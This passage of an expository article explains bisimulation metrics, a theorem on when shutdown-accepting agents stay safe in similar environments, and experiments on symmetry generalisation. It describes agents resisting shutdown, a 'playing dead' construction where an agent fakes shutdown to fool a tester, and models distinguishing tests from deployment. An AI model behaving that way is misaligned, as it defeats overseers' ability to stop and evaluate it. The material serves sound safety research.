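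An engineer who checks the small model first needs the result in the opposite direction, from the abstract model to the full one. Zhang and colleagues prove it in an appendix for properties that meet a condition they call strictness, which the safety test does. Suppose a set of abstract states passes the test, and let s be a full state that φ maps into the set. The observation in s is the same as in its image, so it is safe. Every possible next state of s maps to a possible next state of the image, which is also in the set, so the same argument applies at every later step. The proof does not require φ to be surjective.

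The framework also covers sums over time. Zhang and colleagues note that the signal can be any number that depends on the observation, such as a task reward or an indicator that some event has happened. If the signal measures harm, a full state and its image have the same expected discounted sum of harm under the fixed policy.

These guarantees depend on the harm showing up in the observation. If the observation contains only the reward, φ may merge "at the goal, vase intact" with "at the goal, vase broken". No labelling of observations as safe or unsafe can then distinguish the two, so the theorems cannot be used to protect the vase.

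The main setting also keeps action labels fixed, as bisimulation does, so φ cannot merge T with M. Zhang and colleagues treat an MDP homomorphism as two steps. An adapter first translates the actions, possibly differently for each observation, and then a map such as φ merges states. In the corridor, the adapter would replace "left" and "right" with "towards the lava" and "away from the lava". The observation would also have to hide which side the lava is on, because φ only merges states with identical observations.

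One can also fix the policy first and then remove the side from the observation. No labels are then left to match, and whether φ can merge T and M depends on what the agent does in them. If the agent always steps away from the lava, it reaches the goal from both, so φ can merge them. If it always goes right, it reaches the goal from T but the lava from M, so φ has to keep them separate.

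## Nearly equivalent situations and the shutdown theorem

A small difference can break exact equivalence. If stepping into the lava in a second corridor earns −0.9 instead of −1, no bisimulation or homomorphism matches that corridor with the training corridor T, although any sensible agent would act the same way in both. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states, the bisimulation metric. It is zero when two states are bisimilar and grows gradually as their rewards and transition probabilities differ more.

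Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) used this metric in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* to ask whether an agent that is safe in one setting is also safe in a similar one.

### A distance between states

With discount factor γ, the distance between two states s and t is

d(s, t) = max { (1 − γ) |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) }

where the maximum runs over the actions a, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. The first term compares the immediate rewards and the second compares where the action leads. Other weights are possible, but Ferns and colleagues call 1 − γ and γ a natural choice.

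W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. In a shipping analogy, each state is a depot, the first distribution is the stock at each depot, and the second is the orders there. If shipping one unit from state x to state y costs d(x, y), W is the lowest total cost of filling all the orders.

Let γ = 0.9. In the corridor, "left" gives a reward of −1 in T and +1 in the mirror image M, and both moves end the episode, so d(T, M) = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Suppose two entrance halls each have a single action, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to one of the two corridors. The first hall leads to T with probability 0.9 and to M with probability 0.1. The second has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 0.1 of the probability from T to M, so the distance between the distributions is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The halls are therefore 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018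 apart, whereas exact bisimulation would only classify them as different.

The formula has d on both sides because the shipping costs are themselves distances. One can compute d by starting with all distances at 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, 44 rounds bring every distance to within 0.01 of its true value.

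The optimal values of s and t differ by at most d(s, t)/(1 − γ), so a small distance guarantees similar optimal values. The converse is false, because T and M both have optimal value 1 but are 0.2 apart.

### A distance between whole tasks

Training and deployment usually correspond to two separate MDPs, which we can call X and Y. In 2016 Jinhua Song and colleagues used the same formula with s in one MDP and t in the other, and then built a distance between the MDPs themselves. For every state in X, find the nearest state in Y, and for every state in Y, find the nearest state in X. The distance D(X, Y) is the largest of all these gaps:

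D(X, Y) = max { maxₓ minᵧ d(x, y), maxᵧ minₓ d(x, y) }

where the subscripts x and y run over the states of X and Y.

Let X contain the training corridor T and the end state E, and let Y contain the mirrored corridor M and E. The distance from T to M is 0.2, but the distance from T to E is 0.1, because each move earns ±1 in T and 0 in E. T's nearest match in Y is therefore E, and D(X, Y) = 0.1. Changing the reward for lava from −1 to −0.9 gives a distance of only 0.01.

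### What the shutdown theorem states

Gunter and colleagues equate safety with not resisting shutdown. They reason that a system that seeks power, under nearly any definition of power, will avoid shutdown because it has no power once it can no longer act. A system that misbehaves in other ways but accepts shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would turn it off when they noticed.

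Some states in the model are safe states, which the agent cannot leave once it enters. The designer decides what they stand for. For example, a safe state could mean that the agent has switched itself off or handed control to a human for the rest of the run.

A policy is ε-optimal if its expected return is less than ε below the best possible one from every state. Suppose that in X every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N expected steps, wherever it starts. The theorem states that there is then a tolerance τ, which depends on X, such that the following holds for any MDP Y with the same actions and discount factor. If

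- D(X, Y) is less than τ, and
- every state of Y outside the safe set is more than √τ away from every safe state,

then every ε/2-optimal policy in Y reaches a safe state within N + 1 expected steps. The second condition is called isolation. A smaller τ can bring the two bounds as close to ε and N as one likes.

The proof has five steps:

1. Merge the bisimilar states of X. The longest expected time to shutdown stays the same.
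2. Choose τ smaller than half the shortest distance between any two of the merged states. Each state of Y then has exactly one counterpart among them.
3. The merged states are well separated, so shipping probability between them is expensive. If the Wasserstein distance is small, each transition probability in Y must therefore be close to its counterpart in X. The proof puts them within √τ of each other.
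4. Translate an ε/2-optimal policy from Y to X. Values in the two MDPs are close, so the translated policy is still ε-optimal there and reaches a safe state within N expected steps.
5. For a small enough τ, the differences between the transition probabilities add at most one step.

Isolation ensures that a state of Y whose counterpart is a shutdown state really is one.

The proof also shows how small τ may have to be. In the corridor, T and E are 0.1 apart, so step 2 requires τ to be below 0.05. The mirrored corridor is at distance 0.1, so the proof does not cover it. Step 5 can require a much smaller τ. If an agent shuts down with probability 0.01 at each step, N is 100. The expected time stays below 101 steps only if that probability stays above 1/101, which allows a drop of only about 0.0001. Since step 3 guarantees closeness only to within √τ, this argument needs a τ of about 10⁻⁸. Gunter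 and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted change may be too small to cover the changes people care about.

### Playing dead

To show that the isolation condition is necessary, Gunter and colleagues construct a case in which an agent "plays dead". They start with a safe MDP X that has a single shutdown state, where every action earns 0 and changes nothing. They then build Y by adding a false shutdown state and redirecting to it every transition that led to the true one in X.

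In the false state, one action earns a reward of δ and, with small probability δ, takes the agent back to an ordinary state from which it can earn more. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. All other actions earn 0 and have no effect.

The construction requires δ to be below (1 − γ)ε/(10n), where n is the number of states in X. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and n = 10, the limit is 0.1/100 = 0.001. An agent that keeps trying to escape the false state needs 1/δ steps on average, which is more than 1,000 in this example.

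If δ = 0.0005, the average stay is 2,000 steps. A tester who watches for 100 steps after the apparent shutdown will see nothing happen about 95 per cent of the time.

The metric also barely distinguishes the two states. Let d be the distance between them and assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no distance exceeds 1. Only the escape action behaves differently in the two states. Its rewards differ by 0.0005, which contributes 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005. For the transitions, 0.9995 units of probability travel between the false state and the true one at cost d, and 0.0005 units travel between the ordinary state and the true shutdown state at a cost of at most 1. Hence

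d ≤ 0.00005 + 0.9 × (0.9995 d + 0.0005)

which gives d ≤ 0.005. A smaller δ makes the distance smaller still, so no fixed tolerance can exclude every such case. Yet no policy in Y ever reaches the true shutdown state. Gunter and colleagues compare the example to digital organisms that played dead in computer experiments on evolution.

This failure is partly due to the construction, which removes every route to true shutdown. Even an agent that stayed in the false state forever would fail. Many near-optimal policies do stay there, since with rewards of at most 1 the chance to escape is worth no more than about 0.05. But keeping a route to true shutdown open would not solve the problem. If one action led to true shutdown and another, with the same reward, led to the false state, an optimal agent would choose the false state, because its value is slightly more than 0.

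Discounting makes the two states look so similar. An agent that keeps trying to escape earns δ per step for 1/δ steps on average, which adds up to 1 however small δ is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same rewards are worth only about 10δ. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines versions of the metric without discounting, so differences in reward count in full. The distance between the false state and true shutdown is then infinite, because the agent can return to the false state and escape again, and every stay adds at least 1.

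Removing the discount can also separate states too much. Zurek and colleagues construct an MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, but any two different states are infinitely far apart. They also prove that the distances stay finite under certain conditions. The shutdown theorem uses the discounted metric, so an undiscounted version would need its own proof.

### Limits of the shutdown theorem

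The theorem applies only to policies that are near-optimal in the new setting. "Always go right" earns −1 in the mirrored corridor, where the best policy earns +1, so the theorem does not cover it unless ε/2 is greater than 2. Training in X does not make a network near-optimal in Y. Gunter and colleagues say that their model does not avoid goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

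They expect near-optimality to be realistic mainly in constrained settings, such as chess or the board game Diplomacy. The theorem still covers an agent with a known but flawed objective if that objective encourages it to shut down, for example by discounting future rewards heavily.

Reaching a safe state eventually is also a weak requirement. An agent may resist shutdown for 90 steps, do harm in the meantime, and still meet a bound of 100 steps. Gunter and colleagues point out that one can make any MDP meet the requirement by adding a 1-in-N chance of shutdown to every transition. If N is a million, the expected time to shutdown is at most a million steps, but the MDP has hardly changed and few people would call it safe.

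A stricter definition of a safe state, such as "shut down within five minutes", would not fix this, because the theorem requires the agent to be able to reach a safe state from every starting state. If six minutes have already passed, the agent can no longer reach one, so the expected time from that state is infinite. Permanent harm causes the same problem. If the agent can never leave the lava and lava does not count as safe, then no value of N works for the original MDP, and the theorem does not apply.

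Isolation is also hard to satisfy, because the metric depends only on rewards and transitions. Suppose a computer has an idle mode where the agent earns nothing and which it cannot leave. Idling is then bisimilar to being switched off, so the distance between them is 0 and isolation fails. The designer would have to count idling as safe or give it a different reward.

Checking the conditions also takes a lot of computation. For two MDPs of equal size, the worst-case time to compute the distances grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies that time by more than 32.

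### Letting the action labels change

The standard metric puts T and M far apart because it compares "left" with "left". Taylor's alternative, the lax bisimulation metric, compares each action with the most similar action in the other state. Write

h(a, b) = (1 − γ) |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, b))

for the difference between taking a in s and taking b in t. For each action in s, find the action in t with the smallest difference, and do the same in the other direction. The lax distance is the largest of these smallest differences. It is 0 for T and M, because "left" in T matches "right" in M perfectly, but it is still 0.01 for T and the corridor with slightly milder lava.

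The lax distance is zero exactly when some homomorphism maps the two states to the same image, and it never exceeds the standard distance. Taylor tested it on a 25-cell cross-shaped maze with a reward in the centre. Grouping the cells by their distance from the centre gives seven groups. As the tolerance grew, the lax metric soon reduced the maze to six or seven groups. The standard metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, although neighbours can behave quite differently.

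The shutdown theorem does not directly apply to the lax metric. Gunter and colleagues note that their results extend to other distances if nearby states have similar rewards and transitions for every action label. The lax metric violates this condition, because T and M are at distance 0 while their rewards for "left" differ by 2. Extending the theorem to nearly exact mirror images would therefore require a new proof. Exact mirror images don't need one, because relabelling the actions turns one MDP into the other and every policy keeps its shutdown time.

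Research on lost reward has come further. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the lax metric to pairs of MDPs and prove a bound for any policy that someone transfers from one to the other, whether or not it is optimal. The transfer uses two maps. For each state in the new MDP, one map finds a counterpart in the old MDP, and the other translates the policy's action there into an action in the new state. If the action map always picks the best match and γ is 0.9, the reward lost in the new MDP is at most

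20 × (largest distance between a state and its counterpart) + 19 × (reward lost in the old MDP)

where "reward lost" means the largest gap to the optimal return from any state.

This bound does not assume that the policy is near-optimal in the new setting, but it can be very loose. Tao and colleagues leave out the weight 1 − γ, so the corridor with milder lava is at distance 0.1 from T. For a policy that is optimal in T, the bound is 20 × 0.1 = 2. Even the worst policy loses only 1.9 in that corridor, and the transferred policy loses nothing.

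The bound also assumes that the agent uses the two maps. In the mirrored corridor, the agent would have to recognise the situation as the mirror image of T and swap its buttons, but a network that has learned "always go right" does neither.

Tao and colleagues tested their bound on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, and it held in all 100 trials for each of three discount factors. The measure by Song and colleagues, which supplies the distance D, did not reliably stay above the actual loss. This does not contradict the shutdown theorem, which has its own proof and uses D only to define closeness, but it does mean that a small D does not guarantee a small loss.

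Tao and colleagues also give a version for a fixed policy, which can be adapted to harm. Let Rπ(s) be the expected reward of the next step under policy π, and Pπ(s) the distribution of the next state. The distance is

dπ(s, t) = |Rπ(s) − Rπ(t)| + γ W(Pπ(s), Pπ(t))

and the policy's returns from s and t differ by at most this amount. The proof works for any bounded number attached to each step. If we replace reward with cost, the distance limits the difference in expected discounted harm.

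With the policy fixed, action labels again do not matter. If a policy steps into the lava 5 per cent of the time in T and 7 per cent of the time in M, the distance based on cost is 0.02. For the policy "always go right", the distance is 1. To compute the distance, a developer has to run the network on the mirrored corridor as well, because they cannot infer its behaviour there from its behaviour in T.

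### A language model as a fixed policy

Gunter and colleagues' other theorem also concerns one fixed policy, which they offer as a model of a language model. The state combines an embedding (the list of activations in some layer of the network when it reads an input) with facts about the world that the network cannot observe. The actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that the model can output. The transitions determine which input it receives next. Safety is now the probability of eventually reaching a safe state, so a model with a tiny chance of producing any given output does not automatically count as unsafe.

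The theorem assumes that the policy has a bounded derivative. This means that if an embedding moves by a small amount, the token probabilities change by at most b times that amount, where b is a fixed number. A change to the MDP can move the embeddings, alter the transitions or do both. Its size is

Δ = ½ × n × b × (total movement of all embeddings) + (total change in transition probabilities)

where n is the number of states. If Δ is small enough, the probability of shutdown falls by less than

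Δ × k(1 + k) × (number of safe states)

Here k is 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. The closer λ is to 1, the longer the agent may remain among those states.

This result applies to whatever the network has learned, without requiring a reward function or near-optimal behaviour. A tester can estimate the original probability of shutdown by running the model many times. But the permitted changes are again tiny. Suppose the model shuts down with probability 0.01 at every step and there is one safe state. Then λ is 0.99, k is 100 and the multiplier is 10,100. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by less than one percentage point, Δ must be below about one millionth. With 1,000 states, b = 1 and unchanged transitions, all the embeddings together may move by only about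 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The movements add up quickly in a conversation. If a user words the opening request differently, that wording stays in the history and can shift the embeddings of all later states too.

### Whether rewordings lie close together

Applying the theorem to a reworded request requires the two versions to have nearby embeddings. Gunter and colleagues assume that inputs with similar meanings do, but they report no measurements, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. The trained network that chooses the output also computes the embedding, and it may place two equivalent requests far apart if training never led it to treat them alike. The bound is then too weak to be useful, even if the model responds safely to both.

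Inputs with opposite meanings can also lie close together. "Delete the files" and "do not delete the files" differ by two words. If their embeddings are close and b is small, the theorem guarantees that the model will behave similarly on both instructions, when it should behave differently.

The two small networks from the corridor example show the same effect. The straight-line distance between the training corridor and its mirror image is 2.83 in the signed code and 2 in the checklist code, yet the checklist network was more likely to step into the mirrored lava. A small distance between two situations helps only if both call for the same action.

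The choice of layer also matters. Gunter and colleagues suggest the middle layers, which can represent what the model has understood of its input. Even if two rewordings have similar representations there, the later layers may have a large derivative and so turn a small difference into a large change in the output.

The problem may get worse as models become more capable. Gunter and colleagues expect more capable models to be better at telling tests from real use, which would move the embeddings of test and deployment inputs further apart. Developers can at least check whether this is happening by measuring the distances directly.

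## What ordinary training learns about symmetry

The guarantees described so far apply to policies that are already equivariant, near-optimal or smooth. Standard training does not enforce any of these properties in states the agent never visits. Whether a trained agent has them in a mirrored or reworded situation depends on which of many possible policies training produces.

### What the training data leave open

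Training adjusts the policy π to lower a loss, which we can write as

L(π) = Σ d(s) ℓ(π, s)

Here d(s) is the share of training time the agent spends in state s, and ℓ(π, s) measures how badly policy π does there. If the agent never visits s, then d(s) is 0 and s adds nothing to the loss. Two policies that act the same way in every visited state therefore have the same loss, even if they differ elsewhere. With 20 unvisited states and two actions in each, about a million deterministic policies fit the training data equally well. The network's architecture, its starting weights and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) determine which one the agent learns.

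*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) works out this choice exactly for a simple control problem. In a two-dimensional version, a controller must bring an object to the point (0, 0). At each step, the controller multiplies the object's position by a matrix of learned weights, which are all zero before training, and pushes the object by the result. The penalty is the squared distance from the target, summed over the steps.

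Suppose an object stays where it is unless pushed, and every training run starts at (1, 0). Policy-gradient training learns to push by (−1, 0), which is optimal. The training penalty does not depend on the push from (0, 1), so infinitely many controllers are equally good in training. Policy gradient builds each update only from visited positions, which all lie on the horizontal axis. The push from (0, 1) therefore keeps its starting value of zero, and an object placed there never moves.

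Now suppose that an object left alone jumps back and forth between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training from (1, 0) then also takes the object through (0, 1), so the controller learns something about both. With runs of ten steps, the squared distance left after one step from (0, 1) is at most 0.028, compared with 1 for a controller that does nothing there. Razin and colleagues prove that the learned controller can only respond to directions training has explored, and they found a similar dependence on exploration in experiments with neural networks and non-linear systems.

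More exploration would not help in the corridor example, because no sequence of moves leads from the training corridor T to its mirror image M.

### A lookup table and a network

A lookup table transfers nothing from T to M because it stores them separately. The standard bounds on the reward lost during Q-learning grow with the number of state-action pairs. Cioba and colleagues show that if the algorithm uses a symmetry, the bounds grow instead with the number of orbits, where an orbit is a set of pairs that the symmetry maps to one another. An ordinary table for the three-cell corridor has to learn all six pairs, although they form only three orbits.

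A network does transfer some of what it learns, and we can calculate how much for the one-unit networks from the corridor example. After training, their weights are proportional to the input for T, so the total z for any other state is proportional to that state's overlap with T. To get the overlap, we multiply corresponding inputs and add the results, counting the constant term as an extra input that is always 1.

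| Description of the corridor | Overlap of T with itself | Overlap of M with T | z in M if z is 3 in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one entry per state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed code | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Checklist code | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The sign of the overlap explains why, in M, the signed network leaned towards the goal and the checklist network towards the lava, while the table leaned neither way. The overlap values don't depend on whether M really is a mirror image of T. If the conveyor belt made "right" the only possible outcome, or the designer moved the goal, the overlap would change only if the input changed.

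In deep networks, this overlap is more complicated and can change during training, but the developer does not choose it directly either. An agent may therefore avoid a mirrored hazard for reasons unrelated to the symmetry, and a small change in how the input is encoded could stop it from doing so.

### Permuted goals and shutdown

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses the same gap in the training data to argue that a trained agent is likely to avoid being shut down. It permutes the agent's possible goals instead of its situations.

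They assume that the agent learns a goal, modelled as a reward for each state, which may differ from the reward its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, the platform game with the coin at the right-hand end, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level.

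The agent then meets a new state. One action shuts it down, which takes it to a final state that it visits once. Other actions lead to states it can keep returning to. Training visited none of these, so the argument treats their rewards as interchangeable:

1. Take a goal for which shutting down is optimal. Suppose it gives 5 for the shutdown state and 0.3 for a state where the agent can stay forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying counts as ten visits and is worth 3, so the agent shuts down.
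2. Swap the two rewards. Staying is now worth 50 and shutting down 0.3, so the agent avoids shutdown. The new goal still fits the training data because only unvisited states have changed.
3. Repeat the swap with each of the other states the agent can return to. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown yields n different goals that favour avoiding it, and no two swaps produce the same goal.

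At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that have a preference therefore favour avoiding shutdown. This is 75 per cent with three such states and 99 per cent with 99. The swap in step 2 works whenever the discounted number of visits is above 1, so a higher discount factor makes it work for more states.

Krakovna and Kramar list their premises:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set, with equal probability for each.
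- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The formal setting also requires that the agent never reached the shutdown state in training. If developers had included shutdowns in the training runs, the shutdown state's reward could no longer be swapped freely. Step 2 also requires that the agent could not have gone from any training state to the state that now has a reward of 5. Otherwise, its behaviour in training might no longer be optimal for the new goal, in which case that goal would no longer be in the set.

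The weakest premise is that the agent's goal is drawn at random. Without it, n/(n + 1) is a share of possible goals, not the probability that an agent will have one of them. A random draw would also make the agent's goal work much like a lookup table, since the reward it assigns to shutdown would not depend on how closely shutdown resembles anything in training. Networks, however, generalise by resemblance. The CoinRun agents mostly ran to the end of the level although going for the coin fitted their training equally well, which suggests that training favours some compatible goals over others. That bias could make avoiding shutdown more or less likely than n/(n + 1) implies. Krakovna and Kramar call for work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

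### What DQN and PPO networks represent

If training favours some solutions, the learning objective may be part of the reason. Halvagal and colleagues tested this with a labyrinth that neuroscientists had used to study navigation in mice. To reach the goal, an agent had to choose the correct one of two branches six times. The agents saw an image of the labyrinth from above, could move in four directions, and received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

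One network was trained with DQN, a value-based method, and the other with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Both had two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers. Their architectures differed only in the output layers.

After training, the researchers fed every state through each network and recorded the activations in each layer. They subtracted the average activation and computed the cosine similarity for every pair of states. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of activations point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They then compared the average similarity for all pairs with the averages for pairs equivalent under an MDP homomorphism ("MDP-symmetric") and for pairs with the same optimal action.

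The DQN network had similar activations for MDP-symmetric states, and the PPO network had similar activations for states with the same optimal action. Neither showed much similarity for the other kind of pair. Only 2.4 per cent of pairs were MDP-symmetric, while 30 per cent shared an optimal action, so overlap between the two kinds cannot explain PPO's result. Both patterns appeared before the agents reached their best performance.

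DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect data. DQN reuses old experience, while PPO learns on-policy, from runs of its current policy. To separate the effect of data collection from that of the objective, the researchers trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA(n), which learns values like DQN but on-policy like PPO. In a smaller labyrinth with four levels of choices, its activations grouped the states as DQN's did. This suggests that the objective is the main cause of the difference, at least among these three algorithms.

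A value-based network can be expected to group symmetric states because they have the same optimal value. Halvagal and colleagues note that in this labyrinth the structure of the values coincides with the homomorphism. We therefore cannot tell from this result whether DQN would separate two states that have equal value but different dangers, such as T and the corridor with an empty left end.

The pattern was weaker in two more complex tasks where the researchers could not compute a full homomorphism. They used mirror images as a partial substitute, and counted two states as sharing an action if the trained agent chose the same one in both. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, they compared 500 random states with their reflections. Both networks had similar activations for states with the same chosen action, but only DQN's activations were more similar for mirrored pairs than for random pairs.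 In the video game Pong, DQN's activations were only slightly more similar for mirrored pairs, and PPO's were no more similar. PPO's activations were similar for states with the same chosen action only in its later layers.

### Transfer between Atari games

Halvagal and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect later learning. They trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another for 20 million steps. All three games have a roughly symmetric layout, left to right in Breakout and Space Invaders and top to bottom in Pong.

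With earlier training on another game, DQN ended with a higher average score than without it in five of six combinations, and PPO in one of six. However, most of the differences are small, and each average comes from only three training runs with different random seeds. DQN scored 19.29 on Space Invaders after training on Breakout, compared with 19.27 without that training. Its largest change was a drop on Pong, from 11.78 to 5.89, after training on Space Invaders. The direction of the symmetry differs between those two games, which might explain the drop, but it also differs between Breakout and Pong, where DQN gained slightly whichever game came first.

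A further test compared agents trained on upright screens with agents trained on rotated ones. DQN scored about as well with either, while PPO was more sensitive to the rotation. This shows how well each algorithm learns from rotated screens, but it does not show whether an agent trained on upright screens would cope with rotated ones. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between representations and transfer as a correlation, and suggest testing whether it is causal by training PPO with an added incentive to represent symmetry.

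### The effect of prompt format in a language model

The same study gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a small version of the labyrinth with 15 numbered junctions. The model received a prompt describing the connections, the current junction and the goal, but no training on the task. The researchers shuffled the numbers so that they revealed nothing about the layout, and tried six formats for the same information.

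States with the same best action had similar activations in all six. Symmetric junctions are equally deep in the tree, so the researchers compared the similarity of MDP-symmetric states with that of states at the same depth. The similarity clearly exceeded this baseline when the prompt drew the labyrinth as a tree in text characters, exceeded it by less when the prompt listed the connections in hierarchical order, and did not exceed it when the list was shuffled. Every version defined the same MDP, so whether the model represented two situations as equivalent depended on how the prompt described them.

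### Similar activations and equivariant actions

None of these similarity measurements establishes equivariant behaviour. Suppose two networks each summarise a state in two numbers, and go right if the second number is positive and left if it is negative:

| | Activations in T | Activations in M | Cosine similarity | Action in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 | left, towards the goal |
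| Network 2 | (3, 1) | (1.8, 2.6) | 0.8 | right, into the lava |

Activations on T and M are equally similar in both networks, but only the first network avoids the mirrored lava. Perfect similarity would be worse, because identical activations would force the output layer to choose the same button in T and M, which is wrong in one of them. An equivariant policy therefore requires the network to encode which side the lava is on.

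A better test would be to check whether one fixed linear map turns the activations for each state into those for its mirror image. Halvagal and colleagues propose this but leave it for future work. A positive result would apply only to the activations, so a tester would still have to check the actions. Their agents could also visit both states of a symmetric pair during training, so the experiments do not test what happens when training omits one.

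### Whether rotations carry over from some objects to others

A network might learn the symmetry itself from other examples. An agent that has met many hazards on both sides might then avoid a new one on the right after seeing it only on the left. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) studied the corresponding question in image classification.

In one experiment, researchers rotated images of handwritten digits to eight evenly spaced angles. Nine of the ten digits appeared in training at every angle, but the remaining one, such as 5, never appeared upright. The researchers trained three common types of network, and all three did far worse on upright 5s than on new images of the digit and angle combinations included in training. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy rose gradually when the researchers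 used more angles, which put the training angles closer to the missing one.

To explain this, Perin and Deny used the known result that, in the limit of infinite width, training a network amounts to a calculation with a fixed table of overlaps between inputs. This table, called a kernel, depends on the network's architecture. The corridor calculation above is a very simple case.

A small example shows why seeing other objects rotated need not help. Take two objects, A and B, each in an upright and an upside-down view. The network should output +1 for A and −1 for B, and training leaves out the upright view of A. Let each view have an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.2 with either view of the other object, and b with the other view of the same object. Arrange the four views in a ring so that A and B alternate. Perin and Deny's formula gives the error on the missing view as

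error = (1/λ) / (average of 1/λ over all patterns)

The λs are the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the kernel supports different patterns of outputs around the ring. The λ in the numerator corresponds to the pattern of the correct labels, which switches sign at every step.

If b is 0.1, this λ is 0.7 and the others are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The error is 1.32, so the output for the missing view is 1 − 1.32 = −0.32, and the network classifies A as B. If b is 0.5, the error falls to 0.67 and the output is +0.33, which has the correct sign. Getting the sign right depends on whether the two views of A are similar enough to each other. Seeing B upside down does not teach the network that rotation preserves identity. When b is 0.1, leaving that view out of training would improve the output slightly, from −0.32 to −0.13, because the view is only another example of B that partly resembles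 A.

The theory therefore predicts success when the classes are far apart and the views of each object are close together. Rotations often fail to meet these conditions, since an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture does not already contain. Convolutional networks that average over all positions in their last layer are invariant to shifts by design, and they classified shifted digits without error. They also made few errors on rotated digits, although their design does not guarantee this.

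Earlier experiments had suggested the same. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* that networks were much less invariant to changes in features such as lighting and background for classes with few training examples, even when training corrected for the imbalance. This could matter for safety training, where dangerous situations may be rare.

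### Networks that change their own overlaps

The conclusion that there is no mechanism for learning symmetries depends on the kernel staying fixed. In networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes during training, which is called feature learning. Perin and Deny found that their theory still matched normally trained networks on rotated digits, but they do not rule out that networks could learn symmetries through feature learning in other cases.

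Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, give an example of training that learns symmetries. Their algorithm fits a kernel to the data, measures which input directions most affect the output, adjusts the kernel accordingly and repeats. The task was addition modulo 61, where sums start again from 0 after reaching 60. After training on a random half of the 3,721 possible pairs of numbers, the algorithm added all the other pairs correctly. Its adjusted kernel reflected symmetries of addition, such as the fact that adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the sum unchanged.

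The success depended on which examples the researchers left out. When they trained on every sum except the 61 that add a number to itself, accuracy on those 61 was close to zero. Swapping the two numbers in every sum leaves this training set unchanged. Removing a single random example breaks that symmetry, and in one version of the algorithm it raised accuracy to 98 per cent. Removing examples in swapped pairs, such as 3 + 5 together with 5 + 3, did not help. A larger and more balanced training set can produce worse transfer, which a developer probably wouldn't expect.

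Architecture and input format also matter. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise objects from the coordinates of points on their surface. The training data included copies of each object shifted, rotated or rescaled by limited amounts. The transformers remained approximately invariant under larger changes of the same kind. A simpler network, DeepSets, did little better than guessing on objects shifted further than in training.

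The transformers' activations suggest that they handled shifts by subtracting the position of one landmark point from the others, since relative positions stay the same when the whole object moves. Attention, which combines information from different points, often focused on a single landmark point, and its output tended to oppose the original coordinates. Combined transformations, such as a shift with a rotation, were harder to learn than single ones.

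These results are consistent with the failure on rotated digits, because here the training data included transformed copies of every object. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, extended digit recognition to unseen rotations and shifts, but they used an architecture that learns the transformation explicitly from examples.

Most of this work concerns invariance, where the correct answer stays the same when the input is transformed, but avoiding mirrored lava requires the answer to change with the input. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained a network to predict an arrow perpendicular to an object's surface at each point, so the arrows must turn when the object does. The errors were mostly low, even for larger rotations than in training. However, the network had learned from rotated objects with correctly rotated arrows, whereas an agent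 that has only seen lava on the left has no examples of the correct response to mirrored lava.

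## Tests in new environments and on mirrored positions

Most experiments on learned danger avoidance test agents in new situations that resemble those used in training but are not exact mirror images or rotations of them. Exact transformations appear mainly in tests of chess programs, which judge positions and have no harm to avoid. No published experiment seems to train an agent with a danger on one side only and then test it in the mirror image.

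### Lava in new places

DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* describes a gridworld in which the shortest path to the goal runs beside a lake of lava. After training, the lava shifts by one row and blocks that path, so the agent has to take a slightly longer route. A2C (a policy-gradient method) and Rainbow (an extension of DQN) both did poorly. With only one training layout, a memorised route gets as much reward as a rule for avoiding lava.

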